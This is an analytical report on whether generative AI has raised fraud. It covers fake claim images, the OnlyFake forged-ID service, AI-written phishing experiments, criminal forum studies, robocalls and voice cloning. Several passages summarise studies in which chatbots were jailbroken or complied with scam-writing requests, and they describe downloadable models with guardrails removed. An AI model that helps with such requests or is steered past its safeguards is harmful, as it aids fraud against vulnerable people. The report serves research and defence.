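Wrongly flagging genuine pictures as generated hurts people who have just had an accident or a burglary. *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, September 2026) reports an investigations director's concern that this is happening to genuine footage at a British claims firm. Public awareness of generated pictures may therefore cost honest claimants money even where few people submit such pictures. In Verisk's survey, 36 per cent of Americans worried that an insurer would reject a legitimate claim this way, and only higher premiums worried more of them.

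In Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls*, Gill, an Australian investigator and former police officer, doubts that synthetic pictures are the main problem and says organised criminals there are not particularly sophisticated. They send the same vehicles, damage photos and injuries to several insurers, and rely on the insurers not talking to one another. The Insurance Council of Australia is responding with a shared detection platform that starts with motor claims (San Jose, 2025, *ICA to build national insurance fraud detection platform*). Generators could make repeated photos less common, but repeated vehicles and claimants would still show up when insurers compare records. In the United States, only 27 per cent of the managers Verisk surveyed thought insurers shared suspicious material effectively.

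Insurers also have an advantage over a seller of crabs. When they pay a garage to repair a car, a mechanic sees the car before any money reaches the claimant. A fraudster must then get the mechanic to cooperate or persuade the insurer to pay in cash. Aviva reports a growing role for "professional enablers" who inflate claims, including a few dishonest loss assessors (people who prepare claims for policyholders). Recruiting such a person costs much more than making a picture, and image generators don't reduce that cost.

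### OnlyFake and the $15 passport

Forged pictures of identity documents were sold openly for use in identity checks before general chatbots could make them. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must verify their customers' identities, partly to prevent money laundering, and many accept a photo or scan of an identity document. OnlyFake sold forged pictures for $15, according to 404 Media's 2024 article *Inside the Underground Site Where 'Neural Networks' Churn Out Fake IDs*.

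The journalists ordered a California driving licence with details of their choosing, and received a picture of it apparently lying on a carpet. They used a second document to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. This shows that the fraud was possible, but not how often it worked or whether other firms would have accepted the same picture. Biometric Update's *A big box retail version of synthetic ID* reports that Jumio, a supplier of OKX's verification technology, blamed the exchange's own infrastructure, while OKX said it was investigating.

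404 Media reported in a follow-up that OnlyFake went offline after the story, but the site soon came back. Undercover FBI agents bought five documents from it in May and June 2024, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*. The site had a disclaimer that its products were only for use "as a joke for friends".

*Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that Yurii Nazarenko, a 27-year-old Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in February 2026 to a conspiracy charge with a maximum sentence of 15 years. He had been extradited from Romania in September 2025. From about 2021 to 2024, OnlyFake customers generated at least 10,000 documents, including passports from some 56 countries other than the United States. They could buy up to 1,000 at once.

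OnlyFake had boasted that it could make 20,000 documents a day. At that rate, it would have taken half a day to produce 10,000, the prosecutors' minimum for all three years. The forfeiture suggests that sales were higher than the minimum. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in $150,000, but Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds. He may have sold many more documents, charged more for some of them, or held cryptocurrency that rose in value.

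The site also claimed to use neural networks, the technology behind image generators. The prosecutors' announcement describes a menu for choosing documents and doesn't mention AI, so AI's role in the operation is uncertain. Either way, OnlyFake was a purpose-built forgery service, so it falls outside the definition of an incidental capability gain. It matters here because a general tool would have to beat its price. Earlier forgers needed years to learn the craft, and their customers had to wait for a physical card in the post.

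General-purpose tools followed in the spring of 2025. Soon after OpenAI's new image generator appeared, the Polish investor Borys Musielak published a copy of his own passport that he had made with ChatGPT in about five minutes, and warned that checks based on photos were obsolete. The picture looked convincing, but his demonstration did not show that a bank would have accepted it to open an account. For a criminal who already bought from OnlyFake, a free picture saves at most $15. It makes more difference to someone who would never have found an underground website, but that person still has to want a false account and be able to profit from one.

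### What a picture of a passport cannot supply

Many identity checks require more than a picture of a document. In a liveness check, applicants show their face to a camera, and software judges whether a real person is present and matches the photo on the document. A forged document helps only if the face on it belongs to someone who will sit in front of the camera. Criminals have also tried to replace the face in the video, a method that belongs with the discussion of phone and video fraud.

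Most modern passports also contain a chip with the holder's details, digitally signed by the issuing government. A phone can read the chip and verify the signature. A picture has no chip, so it fails this check however realistic it is. The check is harder to require where many customers hold older documents or driving licences without chips.

Some firms compare the name and document number with official or credit records. An invented person has no such records, so this check tends to shift the limiting step from making a document to obtaining a real person's details.

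After opening the account, the offender still has to receive money, keep the account open while the bank monitors it, and move the money on. Prosecutors said OnlyFake's pictures helped customers launder money, so an accepted document was mainly valuable to people who already had dirty money to move.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how often generated documents succeed. *From fulfilment to finance*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says mobile operators and electronics retailers report more people ordering devices under stolen or fabricated identities. It also cites the fraud-prevention body Cifas's count of 26,000 takeovers of British telecom accounts in the first half of 2025, but a takeover exploits a real customer's account, so it may not require a forged document.

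Older kinds of forgery continue. *California man pleads guilty to making fake id's for delivery drivers*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of New York, describes how American border officers found a laptop and a card printer in a man's car in July 2025. He later pleaded guilty in a case about false IDs for delivery drivers.

### Small payouts and existing customers

The table compares the three kinds of verifier. The refund figures come from the two Chinese cases with known amounts, and the insurance figure is the British average for all detected fraud in 2024.

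| | Refund claim | Insurance claim | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof a lenient verifier accepts | Photo of the goods | Photos and invoices | Photo of a document |
| Further proof it can ask for | Video call, return of the goods | Inspection, repair by a garage, other insurers' records | Live face, chip, official records |
| Gain from one success | About $7 to $28 | About £11,800 | Use of an account |
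| What the claimant already has | A purchase | A policy | Often nothing |
| Who loses first | The seller, even if a platform decides | The insurer | Often victims of a later crime |

Cheaper pictures matter most when the payout is small. If altering a photo by hand took work worth $10 and a generator does it for free, the saving is more than a third of the refund on the crabs, but less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the average detected insurance fraud. Having to do $10 of editing would not have deterred someone planning a £11,800 claim, but it might have deterred a policyholder thinking of adding a scratched watch to a travel claim. Small insurance claims resemble refund claims in this respect.

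An existing purchase or policy removes most of the barrier to making a false claim, because the customer already has something to claim for. But it also ties the claim to a name, an address and a history, so the same person cannot keep reporting torn sheets to the same shop. British insurers can place people they catch on a shared fraud register, which makes it hard for them to get cover elsewhere. These limits restrict how many false claims each customer can make, so growth has to come mainly from new claimants or from groups that recruit other account holders.

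A stranger opening an account has no history to protect and can apply again under another name. If a firm accepts a photo and nothing else, an offender with a bulk package of documents can make hundreds of applications there. If the firm also requires a live face or a chip, each application needs something the package does not contain. Strict checks therefore matter more for identity than for refunds, and one lenient exchange can attract offenders whom several stricter banks have turned away.

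If the argument about small payouts is right, altered pictures should appear mostly in minor home, travel and gadget claims. So far, Aviva has reported AI images particularly in motor insurance, which does not clearly fit. But motor cases make up more than seven in ten of the fraudulent claims it detects, so they could contain the most AI images without having the highest rate. Insurers would need to publish the share of claims with altered pictures, by type and value, to settle this.

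## Phishing emails and novice criminals after chatbots

Forged photographs are useful mainly to people who already have a refund, a policy or an application to attach them to. Chatbots seemed likely to help a much wider range of offenders because they write fluent text and computer code for anyone who asks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, police and security specialists warned that phishing emails would become more convincing and that people without technical skills would take up cybercrime. In the break-even condition, better phishing raises the chance of success and lowers the cost per attempt, while an influx of novices requires a fall in entry cost. The evidence for better phishing is fairly good, though it does not show higher losses, and the evidence for an influx of novices is weak.

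### Four kinds of email

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities and offered each a $5 gift card. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, then sent each person one of four kinds of email, chosen at random. They did not mention phishing until afterwards.

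| Group | Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One ordinary junk email, lightly edited | 12% |
| Human experts | One email by specialists, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, based on public information that the software found | 54% |
| AI with a human check | The same, with a person correcting mistakes | 56% |

The software found accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of its targets and mistook 4 per cent for someone else. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand, while the software did it for roughly four cents.

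The gap between 12 and 54 per cent is too wide to be chance, but it is less certain that the software matched the experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 per cent. The experts also sent everyone the same email, an invitation to join a research project. Students have good reason to open that kind of email, and a different invitation might have done much better or much worse.

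The experiment used models from 2024, and later ones write better. It is now useful mainly as evidence that, by then, a model could match a competent human at the first step of a phishing attack for a few cents.

### From a click to stolen money

A click alone earns the offender nothing, because the victim still has to hand over a password or a payment, and the offender has to use it before anyone notices and then move the money somewhere safe. The researchers did not test these later steps. They estimated the revenue from an email by multiplying the chance of a click, the chance that a click leads to money, and an average gain of $136. For the second of these, they used figures from online marketing, where 0.6 to 7.9 per cent of visits end in a sale, with a median of 2.35 per cent.

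At the median, an AI email brings in about $1.72 and costs five cents, including a cent for sending it. An ordinary junk email brings in 37 cents. Heiding and colleagues calculated that a sender who would otherwise earn a Russian wage makes about $95 an hour with AI and loses $4 an hour without it. That loss depends on their assumption that the sender spends 15 minutes on every ordinary email, whereas real spammers write one and send it to thousands. If the sender reuses the text, the ordinary email makes a profit of about 36 cents, and the AI email makes less than five times as much. The researchers also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high.

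Even a fivefold gain per email does not increase a gang's takings if cash-out is the limiting step. Suppose a gang controls enough bank accounts to receive money from 20 victims a week, and 2.35 per cent of clicks produce a victim. It needs to reach about 7,100 people with the ordinary email or about 1,600 with the AI email, and it steals $2,720 either way. The ordinary emails cost $71 at a cent each and the AI emails cost $79 at five cents each, so the gang has no reason to switch.

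The calculation also assumes that everyone who clicks is equally likely to pay. A more persuasive email may draw in people who become suspicious at the next step, like those in Herley's model of advance-fee fraud who reply but never pay. For that reason too, losses should rise less than clicks.

### Older volunteers in California

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested phishing emails written by chatbots on older people, whom fraudsters often target. With help from Reuters journalists, they recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California and sent them 268 emails. Twelve volunteers (11 per cent) clicked, a rate of 4.5 per cent of the emails sent.

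The test in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* is too limited to support the article's suggestion that AI is arming criminals for fraud on an industrial scale. None of the volunteers received an email written by a person, so the test cannot show whether the chatbots' emails worked better than the phishing emails older people already get. The volunteers also knew they were in a study of emails, and some received three within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

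The 91 emails from Meta's chatbot drew eight clicks, while the 73 from GPT and DeepSeek drew none. But the test used only nine different emails, five of which drew clicks, according to Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters report. The difference may therefore come from what the emails offered, such as free coffee, rather than which chatbot wrote them.

One of the twelve, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently fallen for a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A more persuasive email would not have changed the bank's decision.

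### The jump in reports after ChatGPT

If chatbots had led to much more crime, reports of abuse might have risen after ChatGPT appeared. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for this in two public databases. In AbuseIPDB, network administrators report internet addresses that have attacked or spammed them. In Chainabuse, people report cryptocurrency scams. The method, called interrupted time series analysis, fits a line to the weekly counts and allows it to change on a chosen date:

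weekly reports = a + b × week + J × (1 after the release, 0 before) + d × weeks since the release

J is the jump at the release, and d is the change in trend afterwards. The expected level in the table comes from extending the fitted line to the release date.

| | Abusive addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Total reports | 464 million | 281,115 |
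| Expected weekly level at the release | about 4.6 million | about 950 |
| Jump (J) | 1.12 million, or 24% | 722, or 76% |
| Change in weekly trend (d) | −16,670, could be chance | +10 |

Both jumps are large, and they remain in a model that accounts for the similarity between consecutive weekly counts and for the price of bitcoin. In that model, the continuing rise in cryptocurrency reports could be due to chance.

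The design can show that something changed around the end of November 2022, but not what caused the change. The address data begin in January 2022 and include only one December, just after the release. If attacks rise every December, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include that rise. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks before the release, which could have prompted both scams and complaints about them. More people could also have started filing reports to either database. A comparison series that chatbots could not have affected would help rule out such explanations, but Luu and Samuel did not use one, and they advise caution about cause and effect.

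Reports of abusive addresses jumped at once and then showed no reliable further rise, which also does not fit the adoption of a new tool. Offenders would have needed time to hear about ChatGPT, try it and work it into their methods, so its effect should have appeared gradually. These reports are in any case a poor measure of fraud, since many concern automated attacks on servers.

### What forum users did with chatbots

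People learning to commit cybercrime often ask for help on underground forums, so the forums are a more direct place to look for novices. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre that holds more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years. They released the study in March 2026 and later extended it.

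The evidence about AI comes from a small part of that archive. The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude" and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. For the extension, they collected threads up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 of them.

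They chose some threads for close reading at random, some by topic, and some with a language model that picked out discussions of AI-assisted coding. The model's selection contained the longest and most detailed posts, but it would have been misleading on its own because it missed the most common uses of AI.

Novice criminals gained little from chatbots. Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised "dark" chatbots such as WormGPT, supposedly free of safeguards and trained for crime. Many users begged for free access, but researchers found no significant evidence that beginners built working tools with them. The makers of one such product eventually withdrew it, saying that it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot and that the press had exaggerated it.

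Hughes and colleagues explain this largely by the tools and services beginners could already get. Forum members share or sell ready-made programs, website templates and scripts, and rent out whole services. Novices therefore rarely had to write code even before chatbots, which simplified a step that was already easy. Many beginners also wanted company and status among other hackers, which a chatbot could not give them.

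Experienced users gained more, although the gains were ordinary. They used chatbots in place of web searches and cheat sheets, mainly for general programming, and warned that users have to know enough to notice when the code is wrong. From January 2026 many forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did. Beginners then complained that their projects had become impossible to maintain. Others announced finished software that nobody would buy. Some supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

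Uptake was clearest in schemes that were already automated and earned very little from each attempt. Members filled websites with generated articles to collect advertising money, produced e-books and ran networks of fake social media accounts. These methods still took a lot of copying, editing and checking, and often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. In romance fraud, some offenders used chatbots to keep more conversations going, while others used AI images and voices to make a few approaches more convincing.

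These markets were also reaching the saturation stage of the six-stage model of cybercrime. Google's AI summaries reduced visits to the websites that the advertising schemes depended on, so their owners produced more pages to compensate. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company and that everyone else had grown suspicious of automated messages. AI had made the fraud cheaper, but it also reduced the supply of victims.

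Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the limited effect to *guardrails*, the training and filters that make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. From late 2024, forum users complained that *jailbreaks*, ways of getting around the guardrails, were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Jailbreaks do not expire in this way on models that people download and run themselves, but users found those models slower and less capable. The complaints are good evidence that guardrails cause inconvenience, but not of how many crimes the inconvenience prevented, since some of the people complaining may have used a ready-made script instead.

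### AI among the stages of fraud

Fraudsters also have their own forums. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine communities on Dread, a discussion site accessed through Tor, software that hides users' locations. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 and assigned each community to one of six stages: technical capability, stolen data, techniques, false identities, attacks on banks, and laundering the proceeds.

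Almost 72 per cent of the 50,761 accounts contributed to a single stage, while the 8.8 per cent who were active in three or more wrote 48.4 per cent of the content. The researchers call this second group "bridgers" and suggest that police concentrate on them, especially on 89 accounts that covered all three of the later stages and at least one earlier one. Bridgers' share of the content overstates how unusual they are, because they are more prolific partly by definition: someone who posts twice cannot appear in three stages. However, the 89 accounts had also stayed active for more than two years on average.

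AI terms appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 per cent of the total. The hacking community accounted for 62 per cent of them.

| Stage | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

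The banking community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI is entering through the same well-connected core that holds the forum together. They infer the role of the bridgers, because their figures show which communities mention AI but not which users do. They also report that monthly mentions rose from 1.4 before ChatGPT to 29 afterward. They divide by 35 months to get the later figure, but their stated dates cover about 38, which would give 27. The rise is clear either way.

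Mentions of AI are a rough measure of its use, because the list of terms would miss a fraudster who wrote letters with ChatGPT and never talked about it, and would count one who shared a news story about deepfakes. The near-absence of AI from the laundering community's posts is still informative, because those posts drew the most replies of any stage, typically four against two or three. One explanation the researchers offer is that every laundering problem is different and mistakes are expensive. If so, moving the money remained difficult while AI made earlier steps easier.

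### How much help the models give

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested the models directly instead of relying on offenders' own accounts in forum posts. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. With advice from police and fraud specialists, they wrote three scenarios: a romance scam, an employee tricked by a false chief executive, and identity theft. Each conversation had twelve requests, two for each stage of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims. Some versions stated the criminal purpose and others hid it.

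The team tested fourteen models and graded 20,088 answers for practical help on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 is a refusal, 2 is general information, 3 is a draft that needs work, and 4 is material that a criminal could use immediately. On this scale, 88.5 per cent of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more. On a separate scale for information, 67.5 per cent offered nothing beyond what the specialists thought a basic web search would find. Hiding the purpose of a request raised the score for practical help by 0.86 points on average. Whether the request seemed to come from an amateur or an organised group made little difference.

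Averages across fourteen models understate what a determined person could obtain, because that person can choose the most compliant model and ask repeatedly. Two of the models were downloadable versions with their guardrails deliberately removed, and 22.5 per cent of their answers scored 4 or more. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one usable answer 72 per cent of the time. The true figure is lower because some requests are harder than others, but it is probably well above the average for a single attempt.

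Heiding and Lermen reached a more pessimistic conclusion about guardrails in their 2025 paper. They sent six models 240 requests for scam messages, and four of the models complied with at least 70 per cent of one or more types of request. The two results are compatible. Models easily write phishing emails, which are short and look much like legitimate ones, but they were far less useful for the planning, false documents and evasion of detection that a romance scam requires.

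The Institute's test also has limits as evidence about novices. Another language model graded the responses. On information, it agreed with the human specialists as well as they agreed with one another, but on practical help it agreed somewhat less well. The specialists judged what a web search would provide, but nobody timed beginners using a search engine against beginners using a chatbot. The test covered only text, and it assessed what the models wrote, not what a person could achieve with it.

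### People who never post on a forum

The most serious objection to the forum studies is that they miss two large groups of offenders. Organised gangs have private channels and little reason to discuss their methods in public. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that professional groups account for most of the AI-assisted fraud against companies. Reuters journalists have documented gangs that abducted people and forced them to use chatbots on victims while held in compounds in Southeast Asia. Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, with losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 each. The count is uncertain because victims can only guess whether AI was involved, but the average loss is far larger than the few hundred dollars a week that e-books earn.

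Ordinary people who commit an occasional fraud are missing too. The 745 employees whom AppZen caught with AI-generated receipts didn't need a criminal forum to learn how to ask a chatbot for a picture, and they already had an employer to claim from and a payroll account to receive the money. The finding that novices gained little therefore applies to people who want to become hackers or career fraudsters. Employees, customers and policyholders may gain more, because making the false document was often their main obstacle.

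Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would leave traces even on open forums, because someone would start selling tools, guides or services based on it. This argument is good for complicated techniques, which beginners usually buy from someone more skilled. It is weaker for uses simple enough for an ordinary chatbot, since customers would not need to buy anything else. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use mainstream AI products. Open forums therefore provide better evidence that chatbots have not transformed hacking than that they have left everyday fraud unchanged.

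The studies also date from different times, and most end before the arrival of the most capable agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

| Study | Period or models covered |
|---|---|
| Luu and Samuel | Reports from 2021 or 2022 to October 2023 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Models of 2024 |
| Heiding and Lermen | Models of 2025 |
| Mai and colleagues | Models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 |
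| Sundriyal and colleagues | February 2018 to January 2026 |
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 |

The obstacle that forum users mentioned most often was not knowing enough to spot mistakes, and agents that test and repair their own code could remove it. Beginners were still complaining about it in the first half of 2026, but that may be too early to judge the agents' effect. Stronger models do not necessarily give criminals more help, because developers also improve the guardrails. In the Institute's test, newer models did not score consistently higher, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the least practical help when requests hid their purpose. Downloadable models are a greater concern because their developers cannot withdraw them once someone has removed the guardrails.

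Novices with better code would still have to find a way to make money. The forum members who finished their software in 2026 had overcome the technical barrier but could not sell it. Models that hold the whole conversation with a victim could change fraud more, because they replace the labour that limited advance-fee scams.

AI could also create new offenders by putting programmers out of work. Hughes and colleagues found growing anxiety about programming jobs on the forums, and suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers towards fraud. A programmer who loses a job gives up less in wages by turning to crime, so fraud can bring in less and still be worthwhile. These newcomers would already have the skills that beginners lack, so a forecaster who watched only for unskilled people using chatbots would miss them.

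## Phone fraud after cheap internet calls and cloned voices

People tend to trust a phone call more than an email because it appears to come from a particular number and a particular person. Two incidental capability gains have weakened those signals. Internet calling made the displayed number easy to falsify and calls nearly free, and the low price led to billions of illegal calls. Voice cloning, which became cheap around 2023, lets software imitate a particular speaker from a short recording. Criminals have used cloned voices in some large, well-documented frauds, but there is little reliable evidence of how common such frauds are.

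### Calls for less than a cent a minute

Phoning large numbers of strangers once took specialised equipment, staff and expensive long-distance lines. *Stopping Fraudulent Robocall Scams* (2013), Senate testimony from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how internet calling removed these costs. A caller needed only a computer with an internet connection, and paid less than one cent a minute. This lowered both the cost of starting a phone scam and the cost of each call.

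Internet calling technology was meant for ordinary calls, especially to people abroad. It also let businesses choose the number customers saw, so an agent's call could show the company's main line. The same feature allows *spoofing*, in which a caller displays a false number, such as a bank's.

A *robocall* is an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Schools and doctors use them legally, but since September 2009 American rules have banned most sales robocalls made without written consent. In one FTC case, defendants who had made more than eight million robocalls had to give up over $1.1 million, or about 14 cents a call. Because the calls cost less than a cent a minute, they could be profitable even if almost everyone hung up.

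The offenders also changed. Some of the FTC's early robocall cases involved well-known companies, such as the broadcaster DirecTV and the clothing chain Talbots, but by 2013 the agency was increasingly pursuing fraudsters who hid abroad. These fraudsters did not need technical skill, because other firms would place the calls for them. One such firm allegedly made billions of calls for dishonest telemarketers.

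The table shows robocall complaints to the FTC. The 2016 and 2017 figures come from FTC (2017) testimony. The later figures come from the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), which uses years ending in September.

| Period | Robocall complaints | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2009 | | about 63,000 |
| October to December 2012 | | about 200,000 |
| 2016 | 3.4 million | about 280,000 |
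| January to August 2017 | 3.5 million | about 440,000 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 3.43 million | about 286,000 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 1.10 million | about 92,000 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 1.60 million | about 133,000 |

Complaints to the FTC fell by two thirds between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2024, but the number of calls did not. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates from YouMail, a call-blocking company, of 50 to 55 billion robocalls a year over the past five years. Neither series measures fraud directly, because YouMail's estimates include legal calls and the FTC does not verify complaints.

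Estimates of the illegal part differ. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a study for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, uses YouMail's figures for scam and telemarketing calls. These rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, slightly above the 2019 average. USTelecom (2025), an industry association, says scam robocalls are down more than 80 per cent from their peak. Both could be right if sales calls have replaced scams, because PIRG's figure combines the two. Both organisations also have an interest in the answer, since PIRG campaigns for stricter rules and USTelecom's members would have to follow them.

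### What caller authentication achieved

Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, which led phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for authenticating caller numbers. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how confident the company is that the caller is entitled to use the displayed number. The company receiving the call checks the signature and can then connect the call, label it as suspicious or block it. The largest companies had to comply by the end of June 2021, and smaller ones over the following two and a half years.

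By September 2025, 4,084 of the 9,242 companies registered with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, had fully installed the system. That is 44 per cent, down from 47 per cent a year earlier. This understates coverage, because it counts a tiny provider the same as Verizon. According to The Record, larger companies sign 85 per cent of calls and smaller ones about 20 per cent. Signatures can also be lost on the way. Eight organisations complained to the FCC that older, non-internet parts of the network undermine the system, according to TransNexus' summary of submissions, *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

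A signature identifies the company that vouched for a call, but it doesn't show whether the caller is honest. An industry group traces suspicious calls back through the chain of phone companies. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that in 65 per cent of these traces, the company where the call began had signed it. About 75 traces found a spoofed number on a call signed with the highest level of confidence. In April 2026, the FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* proposed stricter standards for signatures.

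The system has still made spoofing harder. Bercu (2025), who heads the tracing group, told Congress that getting a spoofed call through had become far harder since the Act passed. He has an interest in the group's success, but offenders' behaviour supports his claim. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026) describes a move from mass internet calling to hacked office phone systems and SIM boxes, devices that feed calls into a mobile network so that they resemble ordinary mobile calls. The tracing group believes that SIM boxes cost more and that offenders may have adopted them because their other calls were not getting through. A SIM box also has to be in the United States, where police can arrest whoever looks after it. For these offenders, authentication has probably raised the cost per attempt and the expected penalty.

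The share of traced calls that appeared to come from abroad fell from about half in 2020 to under 10 per cent in 2025. This figure depends on where phone companies say they are based, and tracers found 30 or more unfamiliar companies a month, some of them using stolen identities. The fall therefore does not show that the criminals moved to the United States. In April 2026 the FTC's chairman was still describing robocalls as largely an overseas problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026).

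Fines have been a weak deterrent. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that the FCC referred nine cases to the Justice Department for collection between January 2018 and November 2023, of which the department actively pursued two. Blocking the calls works faster. In 2021 one campaign selling car warranties made more than five billion calls in three months. When the FCC told American phone companies to act against the campaign, its calls fell by 80 per cent within a day. In August 2025 the FCC removed 1,388 companies from the network for failing to file proper robocall plans. These measures can end a campaign, but robocall complaints still rose by 46 per cent in fiscal 2025.

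### From twenty minutes of speech to three seconds

Voice cloning has ordinary uses, such as dubbing films, narrating audiobooks and giving a voice back to people who have lost theirs. In 2016 Adobe demonstrated a program that needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech to clone their voice. A year later a program from Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, needed about one minute, and in January 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system that worked from three seconds. These figures are the developers' own claims, and a longer sample usually gives a better likeness.

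Cloning a voice also became very cheap. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The phone company that put the calls on the network paid $1 million because it had signed them with the highest level of confidence despite a spoofed number. Nobody lost money, so this was not fraud, but the case is unusually well documented because there is a recording, a known maker and a stated price.

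### What the complaint figures separate

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives separate figures for complaints that mention AI. The last column of this table shows AI-related losses as a share of all reported losses from the same type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
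| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and family emergency | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, the offender poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The AI label covers chatbots, pictures and videos as well as voices, so none of these rows measures voice cloning alone. The closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to them, about 0.6 per cent of the AI-related total. The FBI says criminals use voice cloning in these scams, but does not say how many of the callers used it.

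Companies that reported AI-related email compromise lost about $224,000 each, compared with $123,000 for all email compromise complaints. AI may have helped offenders steal more. But companies that lose more have more reason to investigate, so they may be more likely to discover that AI was involved. No comparable AI totals exist for 2023 or 2024, so the figures cannot show a trend.

The totals could be too low or too high. The FBI thinks many victims do not realise that AI was involved, while others may blame AI for an ordinary lie. Opinion surveys cannot correct the totals because they measure worry, which news stories about cloning can raise even if the number of cloned calls does not change. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* summarises a survey by TNS, a company that sells call protection, in which 80 per cent of Americans thought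 impostor scams had increased in 2025 and 77 per cent were concerned about AI impersonation.

### Whether a familiar voice proves cloning

In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, told a Senate committee about a call in which she heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then demanded $1 million, which he later reduced to $50,000. Other parents helped her reach her family, and before paying anything she learned that her daughter was safe. DeStefano was certain that she had heard her daughter, but she could not show that the voice was a clone.

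Victims of family-emergency calls reported hearing a relative's voice long before voice cloning existed. The FTC (2014) described "friend and family" impostor scams to the Senate. A caller who is crying on a bad line is hard to identify, and a frightened grandparent expects to hear the person the caller claims to be. In 2025 American prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a scheme in which callers around Montreal had posed as grandchildren in trouble since 2021. The prosecutors put the losses at $21 million, so human callers could clearly make money from this fraud.

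When cloning is rare, a victim's report that the voice sounded exactly right is weak evidence of a clone. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 20 victims of fake emergency calls heard a clone, and that 90 per cent of them say the voice was exactly right, compared with 30 per cent of the other victims. Out of 1,000 victims, 45 who heard a clone and 285 who heard an ordinary impostor would say this. Only about 14 per cent of these reports would involve cloning.

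Most victims of phone fraud have only their memory of a short, frightening call, and even professionals who can replay the evidence find it hard to tell whether AI was used. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 articles by the charity Full Fact about material that might have been made with AI. The fact-checkers were unequivocal about AI's involvement in only 33 cases.

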